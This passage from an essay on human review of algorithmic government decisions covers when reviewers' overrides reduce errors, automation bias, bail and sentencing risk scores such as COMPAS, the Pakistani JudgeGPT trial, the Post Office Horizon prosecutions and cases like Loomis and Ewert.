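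A record of disagreement shows how reviewers behave over many cases. Guidance from the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone, recommends recording how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and why, and flagging reviewers who routinely agree. The UK regulator warned in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. But the override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are doing their job, because one who never disagrees may be lazy or may be working with a very good machine. Reviewers can also manipulate the rate easily. If managers expect them to override 5% of cases, they can reverse one case in twenty, choosing those where nobody is likely to object.

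An inspector could get better evidence by slipping a few test files into the queue and counting how many the staff correct. Each file would contain an obvious mistake by the software, such as a hotel worker's summer wages recorded in January. She would have to do this without telling the agency when, because it could warn its staff.

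## Do people who review machine results correct them?

Reviewers can fail by accepting a machine's results too readily or by overriding them badly. Regulators worry mainly about rubber-stamping, but a reviewer who overrides badly can leave more mistakes than one who approves everything. An inspector who tests staff by planting mistakes in their files should therefore also count the correct results they overturn.

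### How good a reviewer has to be

A reviewer can be six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one and still increase the number of errors. Suppose Ruth Amsel's agency prepares 1,000 debt notices, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer overturns 30% of the wrong notices and 5% of the right ones. The reviewer corrects 30 mistakes and misses 70, but also overturns 45 of the 900 right notices. The agency ends up with 115 errors, 15 more than without the review.

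Let *e* be the share of the machine's results that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong results that the reviewer overturns, and *f* the share of right results that she overturns. If each case has only two possible outcomes, so that overturning a wrong result always puts it right, the share of errors after review is:

> *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps if this is smaller than *e*, which is true when *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

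> *h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

When a tenth of the results are wrong, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one. If she keeps overturning right results at her current rate, she would have to catch more than 45% of the wrong ones. The ratio needed rises as the machine improves, from more than four when 20% of results are wrong to more than 99 when 1% are. At the 20% error rate, the same reviewer would cut the errors in 1,000 results from 200 to 180.

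Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct, and only 30 of her 75 overrides are.

| Reviewer | Wrong notices overturned (of 100) | Right notices overturned (of 900) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The reviewer above | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| Overrides as often, but chooses better | 60 | 15 | 55 |
| Catches as many mistakes, but overrides too freely | 60 | 135 | 175 |

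The reviewers in the second and third rows both override 7.5% of notices, so an agency that records only its override rate can't tell them apart.

This arithmetic treats every error as equally bad, which may be wrong. If the reviewer cancels a correct notice, the state loses money it was owed, but if she misses a wrong one, somebody like Amsel pays £2,990 she doesn't owe. Anyone who thinks the second mistake is at least twice as bad as the first should keep the reviewer, because her 30 corrections then outweigh her 45 new errors. This defence doesn't apply to Tom Garrick's judge if her overrides mostly put people in jail.

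### Reviewers in the laboratory

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public read short descriptions of defendants and predict who will reoffend. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen compared people who saw an algorithm's prediction with people who didn't. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), those who saw it predicted more accurately but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the machine's.

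Other people make the opposite mistake and follow bad advice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) draws on decades of research showing that even experts scrutinise a case less once an automated system has given its answer. They may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence in front of them. Training and explicit instructions to check the system reduce this automation bias but don't remove it. In an example from outside the laboratory, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

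According to Green, people are both too stubborn and too trusting because they are bad at telling when an algorithm is right. They therefore reject some good results and accept some bad ones. In the terms used above, *h* is too low and *f* is too high.

A machine can also affect a decision when nobody follows its advice. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made mock decisions about bail or sentencing. When they saw risk scores, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. Garrick's judge might disagree with his score of 8 and release him, but the score could still make her think more about whether he would flee and less about his job and family, even if she sincerely said that she had made up her own mind.

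Participants in such experiments usually have the same few facts as the algorithm, so they can't contribute anything it lacks. A real judge might learn, for example, that the defendant was in hospital when he missed his hearings. But a real judge also has to deal with irrelevant details, tiredness and a long list of cases, which the experiments mostly leave out.

### Judges who disagree with the score

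Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overrode the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the offender's age, marital status, job and race helped predict when judges did so. Black offenders got longer sentences, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient ones. The scores also had less influence over time, whereas we would expect their influence to grow if judges were slowly giving up their own judgment.

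Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. This estimate assumes that the people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same scores, which may not be true if judges imprisoned them for reasons the scores missed. It is also unclear how many overrides were mistakes. A judge may know that a young man is likely to reoffend but spare him prison because she thinks it would be too harsh. That reason can't excuse harsher sentences for black offenders, though, and Green cites several other studies in which judges treated black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score.

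Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some judges outperform a bail algorithm when they override it. They studied 62 judges in a system that assigns cases at random, so differences between the judges' results are unlikely to reflect differences between their defendants. To find out why some judges did better, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm hadn't used. The better judges were much less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address outside the state, although an out-of-state address did little to predict how a defendant would behave. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because knowing more than the machine helps only if the judge can tell which of the extra facts matter.

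The strongest evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect real judges' decisions (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The judge at a first hearing had to choose between releasing the defendant on a signed promise to return and demanding cash bail. In 948 randomly chosen cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, the points table that gave Garrick a 5, and a recommendation based on it, while in another 943 the judge received neither.

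*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions in the two groups. It counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well without it, and release on a promise as a mistake if the defendant then missed a hearing or committed a crime.

Nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved on a promise alone, but random assignment largely solves this problem. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 defendants would return on a promise. If the judge releases 600 of those 700 on a promise when using the scores, the other 100 had to post bail needlessly. If the judge releases 580 without the scores, that number is 120. The true figure may not be 700, but it is about the same in both groups, so the difference between them is still about 20.

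The scores changed some of the judge's decisions but made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, compared with 69.9% when the researchers worked out the recommendation but didn't show it. Most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, so the 75.5% alone doesn't show that the judge relied heavily on the machine. This is a problem for any legal test that infers reliance from how often people agree with a score, as the Court of Justice partly did in *SCHUFA*.

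The judge rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for release on a promise, so most of the overrides were lenient. By contrast, Green reports that judges in several other American courts used overrides mainly to detain people. The Dane County judge's overrides also seem to have been sensible. Following every recommendation would have led to more mistakes about missed hearings and new violent crimes than the judge made, mostly because the recommendations were too harsh.

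These are interim data from only one county, so they don't show that risk scores never help. But they count against the idea that a judge who sees a score will simply obey it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi go further and conclude that there is no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores. They may be right about judges on average, but we can't infer much from an average about how a judge behaves with forty cases in one morning. Their conclusion also doesn't extend to police officers or benefits staff, who may have less authority to disagree with a score and less practice at it.

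### Whether readable models help

Replacing an opaque model with a readable one may not help people notice its mistakes. According to Green, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that being able to see how a model worked made people worse at detecting and correcting its errors. Cynthia Rudin's argument for readable models in court would be stronger if they helped judges notice mistakes.

After-the-fact explanations don't help much either. In other experiments that Green cites, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, sometimes even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. An official who reads a sensible explanation may feel that somebody has already checked the recommendation.

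This weakens one argument for transparency but not others. A defence lawyer with a week to prepare may find problems in a published points table that a judge would miss during a hearing, such as the discrepancy over the violence flag. Readability may therefore mainly help people who have the time and a reason to look for faults. Garrick needs the explanation whether or not it makes his judge more accurate.

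### Judges and officials with language models

These studies used models that produce numbers or categories, but judges have begun to use systems that write text. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) describes a late 2025 survey of 502 randomly selected American federal judges, of whom only 112 answered. More than 60% of those who answered had used generative AI in their judicial work, though fewer than a quarter used it daily or weekly. Judges interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

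By far the largest trial took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to Pakistani statutes and about 128,000 court rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. Of these judges, 1,197 received the assistant and training in how to use it, 180 received the assistant with only a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course.

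Trained judges sent JudgeGPT about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who had taken only the general course. Courts where about a fifth of the judges had early access and training resolved roughly 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases didn't rise. A language model compared each judge's opinions from before and after the trial and rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other.

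This is impressive evidence of productivity, but the trial didn't measure whether the judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Appeals are at best an indirect sign of this. A litigant can't appeal against an invented precedent that neither side has noticed, and higher courts may take years to find the errors that people do appeal. The judges' written opinions might also read better even if more of them were wrong.

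In the chat records, nearly 60% of prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the assistant to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from the judge. We can't tell how carefully judges checked the answers. But if a judge signed an order the assistant had written without thinking the case through, a litigant could lose a right because of reasoning that no human had followed.

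Training seems to have made this less likely. It led judges to ask JudgeGPT fewer open-ended legal questions, where fabricated answers are more likely, and to use it more for summarising and improving text. It also seems to have encouraged them to reach a decision first and then ask JudgeGPT to help carry it out.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a much smaller trial with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, these officials send follow-up questions. In the trial, a language model suggested topics and drafted the questions, and the officials edited them. Each official worked with the model in some weeks and without it in others. They produced 788 drafts for 200 past claims, and senior staff compared drafts without knowing which involved the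 model.

All eight officials found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance, and the senior staff saw no clear difference in quality. The tool may have helped two officials whose unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', but two people are too few to tell. The trial is a good reason not to rely on reviewers' own opinions of how much a tool helps them.

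The officials' unaided drafts were also better than the questions the agency had originally sent for the same claims. In 105 comparisons, senior staff preferred the trial drafts 56% of the time and the original ones 26% of the time. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the officials may have been unusually skilled, had more time than usual, or taken more care because they knew they were in a study. If people are more careful in trials than at work, trials will tend to overstate how well human review works.

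Neither trial tested the final decision to take away a right. Both used models weaker than today's, and better models could make review harder because, under the break-even condition, reviewers must be more selective about which results they change when a model makes fewer mistakes.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that government rules on algorithms depend on an ability to oversee them that people mostly lack. He examined 41 laws, proposals, court rulings and guidance documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise that officials have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He thinks none of these approaches reliably protects people. Officials can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a signature, and discretion lets them override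 the machine badly. "Meaningful" involvement usually requires some mixture of authority, understanding and independence from the machine, and he thinks these are either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve.

He also thinks these rules can make things worse. An agency that couldn't defend letting a bad algorithm decide cases can defend using it by saying that a human makes the final decision. If people trust that human to catch the mistakes, they have less reason to ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

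Green's main example is *Loomis*. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS but allowed judges to consult it, as long as they used their discretion and the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court didn't trust COMPAS enough to let it do that, he argues, it should have kept COMPAS out of sentencing.

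Green's objection seems right even if a score is used only to confirm a judge's decision or prompt her to look at the file again. The score affects the sentence if looking again sometimes changes her decision, and is useless otherwise.

Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the wrong people. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said the software hadn't failed, although he had put its error rate at 96%. The detectives deserved some blame for trusting the software, but they hadn't chosen to buy it.

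Green doesn't propose to abolish human review. He wants agencies to justify each system before they use it, in two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for this decision. It must show that the algorithm is trustworthy and respects fundamental rights, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes actually works.
2. The agency publishes its justification, and may not use the system until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

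This would probably have helped Amsel more than another signature on her notice. To justify the averaging, her agency would have had to test it on past claims, and a few hotel workers' payslips would have revealed the problem before the agency sent any letters.

But approval in advance can't replace a considered position on an individual case, any more than a legislature's vote for a risk score can. Public review may also be weak in practice, since few people will read a technical report about unemployment benefits and those most at risk may have little influence. Green's proposal is best seen as an additional requirement that stops an agency from using a reviewer to excuse a system it couldn't otherwise defend.

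### Better-designed review

Defenders of human review can reply that most of this evidence concerns badly designed review. Green partly agrees and says that how far review can be improved is an open empirical question. He cites experiments in which people worked better with algorithms if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's suggestion. He also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

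But he doubts that training and design can solve the whole problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they think it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

This is a strong objection to asking Garrick's judge whether an 8 should have been a 7. It is much weaker if she is looking for information the program didn't have, such as his hospital visit. It hardly applies to Amsel's case, because an official with her payslips doesn't need to predict anything. Review therefore seems most promising when people check the records, look for missing facts and make sure the right rule applies, though most of the experiments test predictions.

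Another idea is to direct reviewers to the cases that most need attention. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) proposes using a language model in cases where the defendant never responds and the court may rule for the other side by default. The model would check each legal requirement, flag the cases most likely to contain errors, and quote the passages it relied on. Court staff and judges would still make the decision. The quotations make the model's claims easier to check, but they don't help reviewers find problems it fails to flag. Staff may also check unflagged cases less carefully, which is a form of the automation bias Green describes.

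Systems could also indicate when a prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. The system can hide an uncertain prediction, so that the official decides without it, or show it with a yellow warning flag. Predictions are often less certain for groups that are rare in a model's data, so hiding uncertain predictions could mean longer delays and less consistent decisions for members of those groups. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag, mainly because they think it is easier to defend under British discrimination law. They haven't tested whether it improves decisions, and they note that people often misread information about uncertainty.

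An agency could test any of these designs by giving reviewers files with known answers and measuring *h* and *f*. This is fairly easy for debt notices, because somebody can recalculate each debt from the claimant's payslips. A court can do it only in part, because it never finds out whether the people it jailed would have returned to court.

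## How does the principle apply to detention, evidence and punishment?

Software can help put someone in prison at almost every stage of a criminal case, and different people need to understand it at each stage. Suppose the case against Tom Garrick continues after his eleven weeks in jail. Police software may have picked him out as a suspect, another program may supply evidence at his trial, and more scores may affect his sentence and chance of parole.

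### Arrest and bail

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR, covers European police when they investigate crime, along with prosecutors and prisons. Its Article 11 requires each EU country to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country may make exceptions by law, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human at the authority intervene. The article also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as race or health.

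Unlike the GDPR, Article 11 makes no exception for people who consent, which is sensible because a suspect can hardly refuse. Otherwise it has the same weaknesses. Suppose a camera system matched Garrick's face and automatically ordered his arrest. A parliament could authorise this as long as an officer would look at the match if Garrick asked, but he might already be in a cell by then. The police might also avoid the ban by having an officer glance at the match and approve it. The strong reading would require the officer to judge for herself, before the arrest, that the match was right.

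At the bail hearing, the judge has to decide whether Garrick will flee or commit a crime if she releases him. No court has convicted him, and a prediction is usually the only ground for jailing someone before trial. A convicted burglar, by contrast, may deserve some punishment even if a prediction about him is wrong. If the judge can't assess the prediction about Garrick, she can't assess the ground for jailing him, so the reason for his score of 8 and the error rate are especially important here.

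The legal scholar Andrea Roth (2024), in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, would forbid courts from detaining anyone solely because of a risk score. That rule is probably too weak, because Garrick's judge could comply by mentioning the charge as well as the score. The French ban on basing judgments on personality profiles is much stronger. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge often disagreed with the scores, which is some reason to trust judges with them, but a judge can disagree with a score without understanding it.

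### Evidence

At trial the court has to decide what Garrick did, and it may rely on software to do so. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't. The UK Government's consultation paper *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

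Judges originally made this presumption about mechanical instruments. The legal commentator David Allen Green explains in *Computer says guilty* (2023) that Parliament reversed it for computers in 1984. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, the prosecution had to show that the computer was operating correctly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and the presumption has applied to computers again since 2000. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the change.

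At about the same time, the Post Office introduced an accounting program called Horizon in its branches, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Solicitors Journal puts the number of convictions between 2000 and 2015 at over 700. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported total of more than 900 since 1999.

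The presumption meant that the Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon worked unless a subpostmaster first showed that it might have been faulty. Suppose the screen showed that £6,000 was missing, and she had only her word that she hadn't taken it. The evidence of a fault would be in error logs and engineers' records that she didn't have and might not know about. She needed those records to show that Horizon might have been faulty, but a court might not order a search for them until she had shown it.

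Hundreds of subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office together. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls, according to Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute on 24 May 2024.

The Horizon convictions show why a considered position isn't enough without understanding. Some of the jurors who convicted subpostmasters may have weighed the evidence carefully and sincerely concluded that the defendant was a thief. They could have done so without anyone in the courtroom knowing whether Horizon's figures were accurate. The intermediate rule, which requires only a considered position, would have allowed those convictions.

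Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and stopped taking responses that April. In September 2026 it was still promising on its website to provide a summary of the responses "in due course", and the presumption remains in force.

Restoring section 69 would be a crude solution. The UK Government points out that courts might now apply it to every text message and email, and that prosecutors rely heavily on digital material in fraud and rape cases. The old section may not have been much protection. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that in June 2026 people were still disputing convictions connected with Capture, an accounting program that some Post Office branches used in the 1990s, when section 69 was in force. If those convictions are unsafe, requiring the prosecution to show that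 the computer worked didn't prevent them.

Ministers have suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out evidence that a device merely records. That distinction seems reasonable for photographs and text messages, but they also want to leave breathalyser readings out of the reform, and software calculates those. Roth describes an American case in which an expert examined the code of one such machine, the Alcotest 7110, and documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect the reading. The court required changes to the program but still admitted the results, partly because the expert couldn't say with reasonable certainty that an error had affected the case at hand.

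A better approach is to test software before anyone relies on it in court. A lawyer can ask an eyewitness how dark the street was, whereas cross-examining a program is impossible and even its programmer can say little about a particular result. Roth therefore proposes four principles:

1. Independent experts should test the software for errors and bias before prosecutors use its results.
2. The defence should get proper access to the software before trial, and should be able to use the same technology to look for evidence of innocence.
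3. Defendants should be able to challenge the results with the help of experts, and somebody should represent the defence when developers design and test the software.
4. People who are competent to assess the evidence should make the important decisions about a defendant's liberty.

Access would include running the program with different inputs, much as a lawyer asks a human expert, "What if the sample had been smaller?" A subpostmaster's expert could have re-entered her transactions to see whether money went missing. But some faults appear only in unusual conditions, so the expert would also need the program's past results and sometimes its source code. Roth would not let companies withhold code that matters to a criminal case by calling it a trade secret.

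Her discussion of DNA software shows that accuracy tests can miss some errors. Programs such as TrueAllele calculate how much more likely the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if he hadn't. Scientists can test how often a program wrongly links people to samples, but they can't test whether its figure is ten times too high, because there is no true figure to compare it with. The Pennsylvania court that thought scientists could test TrueAllele without seeing its code was therefore only partly right. If the jury hears a figure, independent experts may need to examine the assumptions and code that produced it.

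Under these principles, an expert understands the method, the defence looks for faults in it, and the jury has to grasp what the result shows and how it could be wrong. Roth suggests that a human expert who could be liable for injustices caused by mistakes should vouch for a machine's results. That seems enough for the strong reading, as long as the jurors don't simply take the expert's word. It would be unreasonable to require every juror to read source code.

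### The verdict

In 2025 a criminal appeal court in Esquel, in southern Argentina, annulled a conviction because the trial judge had left a chatbot's text in his ruling. The text introduced a revised passage that was ready to copy and paste. The court held that a judge may not delegate the reasoning behind a verdict to a machine. It could not work out from the ruling how the judge had reached his conclusion, and it ordered a new trial.

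The chatbot may only have polished a passage that the judge had already thought through. If so, the court annulled a verdict that satisfied the principle. But the court had no reliable way to find out, and the defendant shouldn't have to serve a sentence on the assumption that his judge had probably done the thinking, because the state can retry him but can't give back the time he spends in prison.

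The problem came to light only because the judge carelessly left one line in the ruling. Without that line, the ruling might have looked like any other. Courts that want to enforce a ban on delegated reasoning will mostly catch careless judges unless they have better evidence, such as a record of what the judge asked the chatbot and a note of the verdict he had in mind beforehand.

### The sentence

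Eric Loomis's appeal is the leading case on secret scores at sentencing. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State v. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the terms let the judge consider them.

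The judge received a report on Loomis that included his COMPAS scores. The scores, shown as three bars on a scale of one to ten, indicated a high risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending. The report included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether somebody goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

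Loomis first objected that he couldn't check how COMPAS had produced his scores, because Northpointe, the company that developed it, treated its formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he had seen everything the judge had seen. He had the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and he could have corrected any mistakes.

That reply deals with only one kind of mistake. Loomis could check that he had 12 arrests on his record, but he couldn't find out how much they raised his score or argue that they should count for less. It is also odd to be reassured that the judge knew no more than he did, since this meant nobody in the courtroom could explain the scores.

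Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex, but he and the state disagreed about how it did so. He believed it counted being a man as a sign of risk, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, but it did not establish which account was right.

His remaining objection was that the scores described a group and not him. Wisconsin's corrections department itself said that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision could get a medium or high violence score without ever committing a violent offence. The court answered that a judge could still use the score as one piece of information among many when sentencing a particular person.

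The court upheld the sentence but set rules for future cases. A judge may use the scores to help decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether supervision in the community would be safe, and what conditions to impose. The scores may not determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

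These rules are hard to follow together. Suppose two burglars with similar records both face prison, and the judge diverts one because he has a low score. The other goes to prison because he doesn't have one. The judge has obeyed the rule on diversion, yet the scores seem to have determined who went to prison.

The court also required every report that includes COMPAS scores to warn the judge that:

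- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
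- the tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

A judge who reads this learns that she doesn't understand the score. She may become more cautious, but she doesn't learn how much weight to give a score of 8. The warning about race is especially unhelpful because it mentions a dispute without explaining it.

The dispute is about what makes a score fair. Suppose COMPAS labels 500 of 1,000 black defendants and 250 of 1,000 white defendants as high risk. In both groups, police later arrest 60% of the people with that label and 20% of the rest. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the ground that a label corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups. But among the people whom police don't arrest again, 200 of 600 black defendants (33%) had the high-risk label, compared with 100 of 700 white defendants (14%). Angwin and colleagues criticised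 this kind of difference. As Roth explains, a score can't be equal in both ways if the groups have different rates of rearrest. A judge needs at least this much explanation, and the actual figures, before she can decide what to do about the problem.

The judge who sentenced Loomis hadn't seen these warnings. The court admitted this but thought it didn't matter, because the judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But he had named the risk assessment as a reason at sentencing, and courts are usually suspicious of reasons that officials give only after a challenge.

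Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately that judges may *consider* COMPAS but not *rely* on it. Ben Green's objection to the ruling also applies to this distinction, because a score worth considering must sometimes change the sentence. When it does, the judge has relied on it to some extent.

Justice Abrahamson made the more useful proposal that judges be required to explain on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the particular sentence. Faking such an explanation is harder than receiving a warning, although a court could still paste in a standard paragraph. She also admitted that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS" had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. She thought the court was wrong to refuse to let Northpointe file a brief.

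One justice said the court didn't understand the tool, but the court approved it on the condition that other judges were told this. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017.

Chinese courts have used another kind of sentencing software, which compares a case with similar earlier ones and can suggest a sentence or alert the judge if her draft is unusually harsh or lenient. China's Supreme People's Court said in its 2022 opinions on artificial intelligence that software may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use its results only for reference and remain responsible for the judgment.

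This kind of assistance can be easier to understand than a COMPAS score. If a program reports that similar burglars got between two and three years, the judge can read those cases and check whether they really are similar. The greater danger is that judges will feel pressure to follow the recommendation. Rachel Stern and her colleagues describe in *Automating Fairness?* (2021) how Chinese courts use automated analysis to monitor judges as well as to make their decisions more consistent. If a judge's superiors learn whenever she departs from the usual range, she may impose three years to avoid having to explain herself, even though she understands the recommendation and believes four years is right.

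### Prison

Scores can keep affecting prisoners long after sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The results had helped to determine his security classification, whether the service recommended him for parole, and whether he could leave prison temporarily under escort. In the Supreme Court case *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), he argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous people like him.

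The trial judge accepted expert evidence that the tools were probably less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but the expert couldn't say how much less. The difference might be small enough to tolerate or so large that nobody should use the results. The prison service had known about the concern since 2000 and had done no research to settle it.

The outcome therefore depended on who had to show whether the tools were accurate. An appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that they were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that he didn't have to prove that his scores were wrong. A statute required the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about offenders accurate, and the majority held that the service had broken it by using the tools for years without checking them.

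The two dissenting judges thought the statute only required accurate records of the scores. Under their reading, the service would have to correct a 7 that a clerk had mistyped as an 8, but it wouldn't have to check whether an 8 was meaningful for an Indigenous prisoner. The majority's view is much more useful to prisoners, who can check their own records but can't run a study of thousands of other people.

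Ewert won only a declaration that the service had broken the law. The court didn't order the service to stop using the tools or to reconsider his security classification. His constitutional claims failed because he hadn't shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, or that using them had no rational connection to the service's aims. Still, the court placed the duty to investigate on the service, the only party that could realistically do so. Wisconsin's judges faced a similar gap because nobody had validated COMPAS there, but they only told sentencing judges about it.

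### Should the principle be stricter here than in civil cases?

The most obvious reason for a stricter rule is that prison is a grave loss. If Ruth Amsel wins her case, the agency can repay her with interest, but nobody can give Garrick back his eleven weeks. A conviction also condemns the person, so by Taylor's argument somebody must endorse it on the community's behalf.

The presumption that the computer was right is also hard to reconcile with the criminal standard of proof. A civil court usually decides for whichever side is more likely to be right, but a criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. We accept that some guilty people will go free because we think it worse to convict the innocent. If nobody knows whether Horizon could report a shortfall that didn't exist, that uncertainty should count in the defendant's favour.

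Roth adds that people can make exceptions when a rule would produce an unjust result. A jury can acquit somebody who technically broke the law, and a judge can show mercy. Roth would let machines settle some simple facts, such as whether a traffic light was red, but leave people to decide whether the driver was reckless. She would also keep the jury's power to acquit against the evidence.

In *Automatic – for the People?*, a review of one of Roth's earlier articles, Zarsky (2016) doubts that mercy is worth so much. Zarsky suggests that human mercy may often be a privilege of the elite, while a machine that shows none at least treats everyone alike. The objection is serious because there is evidence that Virginia's judges departed from recommendations in ways that left black offenders with longer sentences. But it is a better reason to check how judges use their discretion than to remove it.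 If judges show mercy mainly to people who resemble them, a court can publish the figures and review the cases.

A stricter rule also has drawbacks for defendants. Testing software and giving lawyers time to examine it may delay trials, and some defendants will spend the delay in jail. Machine evidence can also clear people. According to Zarsky, Roth complains that the state uses machines to stop guilty people from going free but resists when defendants want to use them to avoid wrongful convictions. A rule that kept out every program the court didn't fully understand could make this imbalance worse. The principle doesn't require such a rule, because it restricts only how people may *lose* rights. A court could admit a DNA result that raised a reasonable doubt about Garrick's guilt even if the same program would need much more testing before it could help to convict him.

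The most convincing objection is that "criminal" and "civil" are poor guides to how much a person stands to lose. People usually lose less from a speeding fine than from an eviction, and few parents would rather lose custody of a child than spend a week in jail. Roth herself mentions red-light cameras, which in the United States lead only to a ticket in the post, not a criminal record. It would be strange to require careful human judgment for every ticket but not for an eviction.

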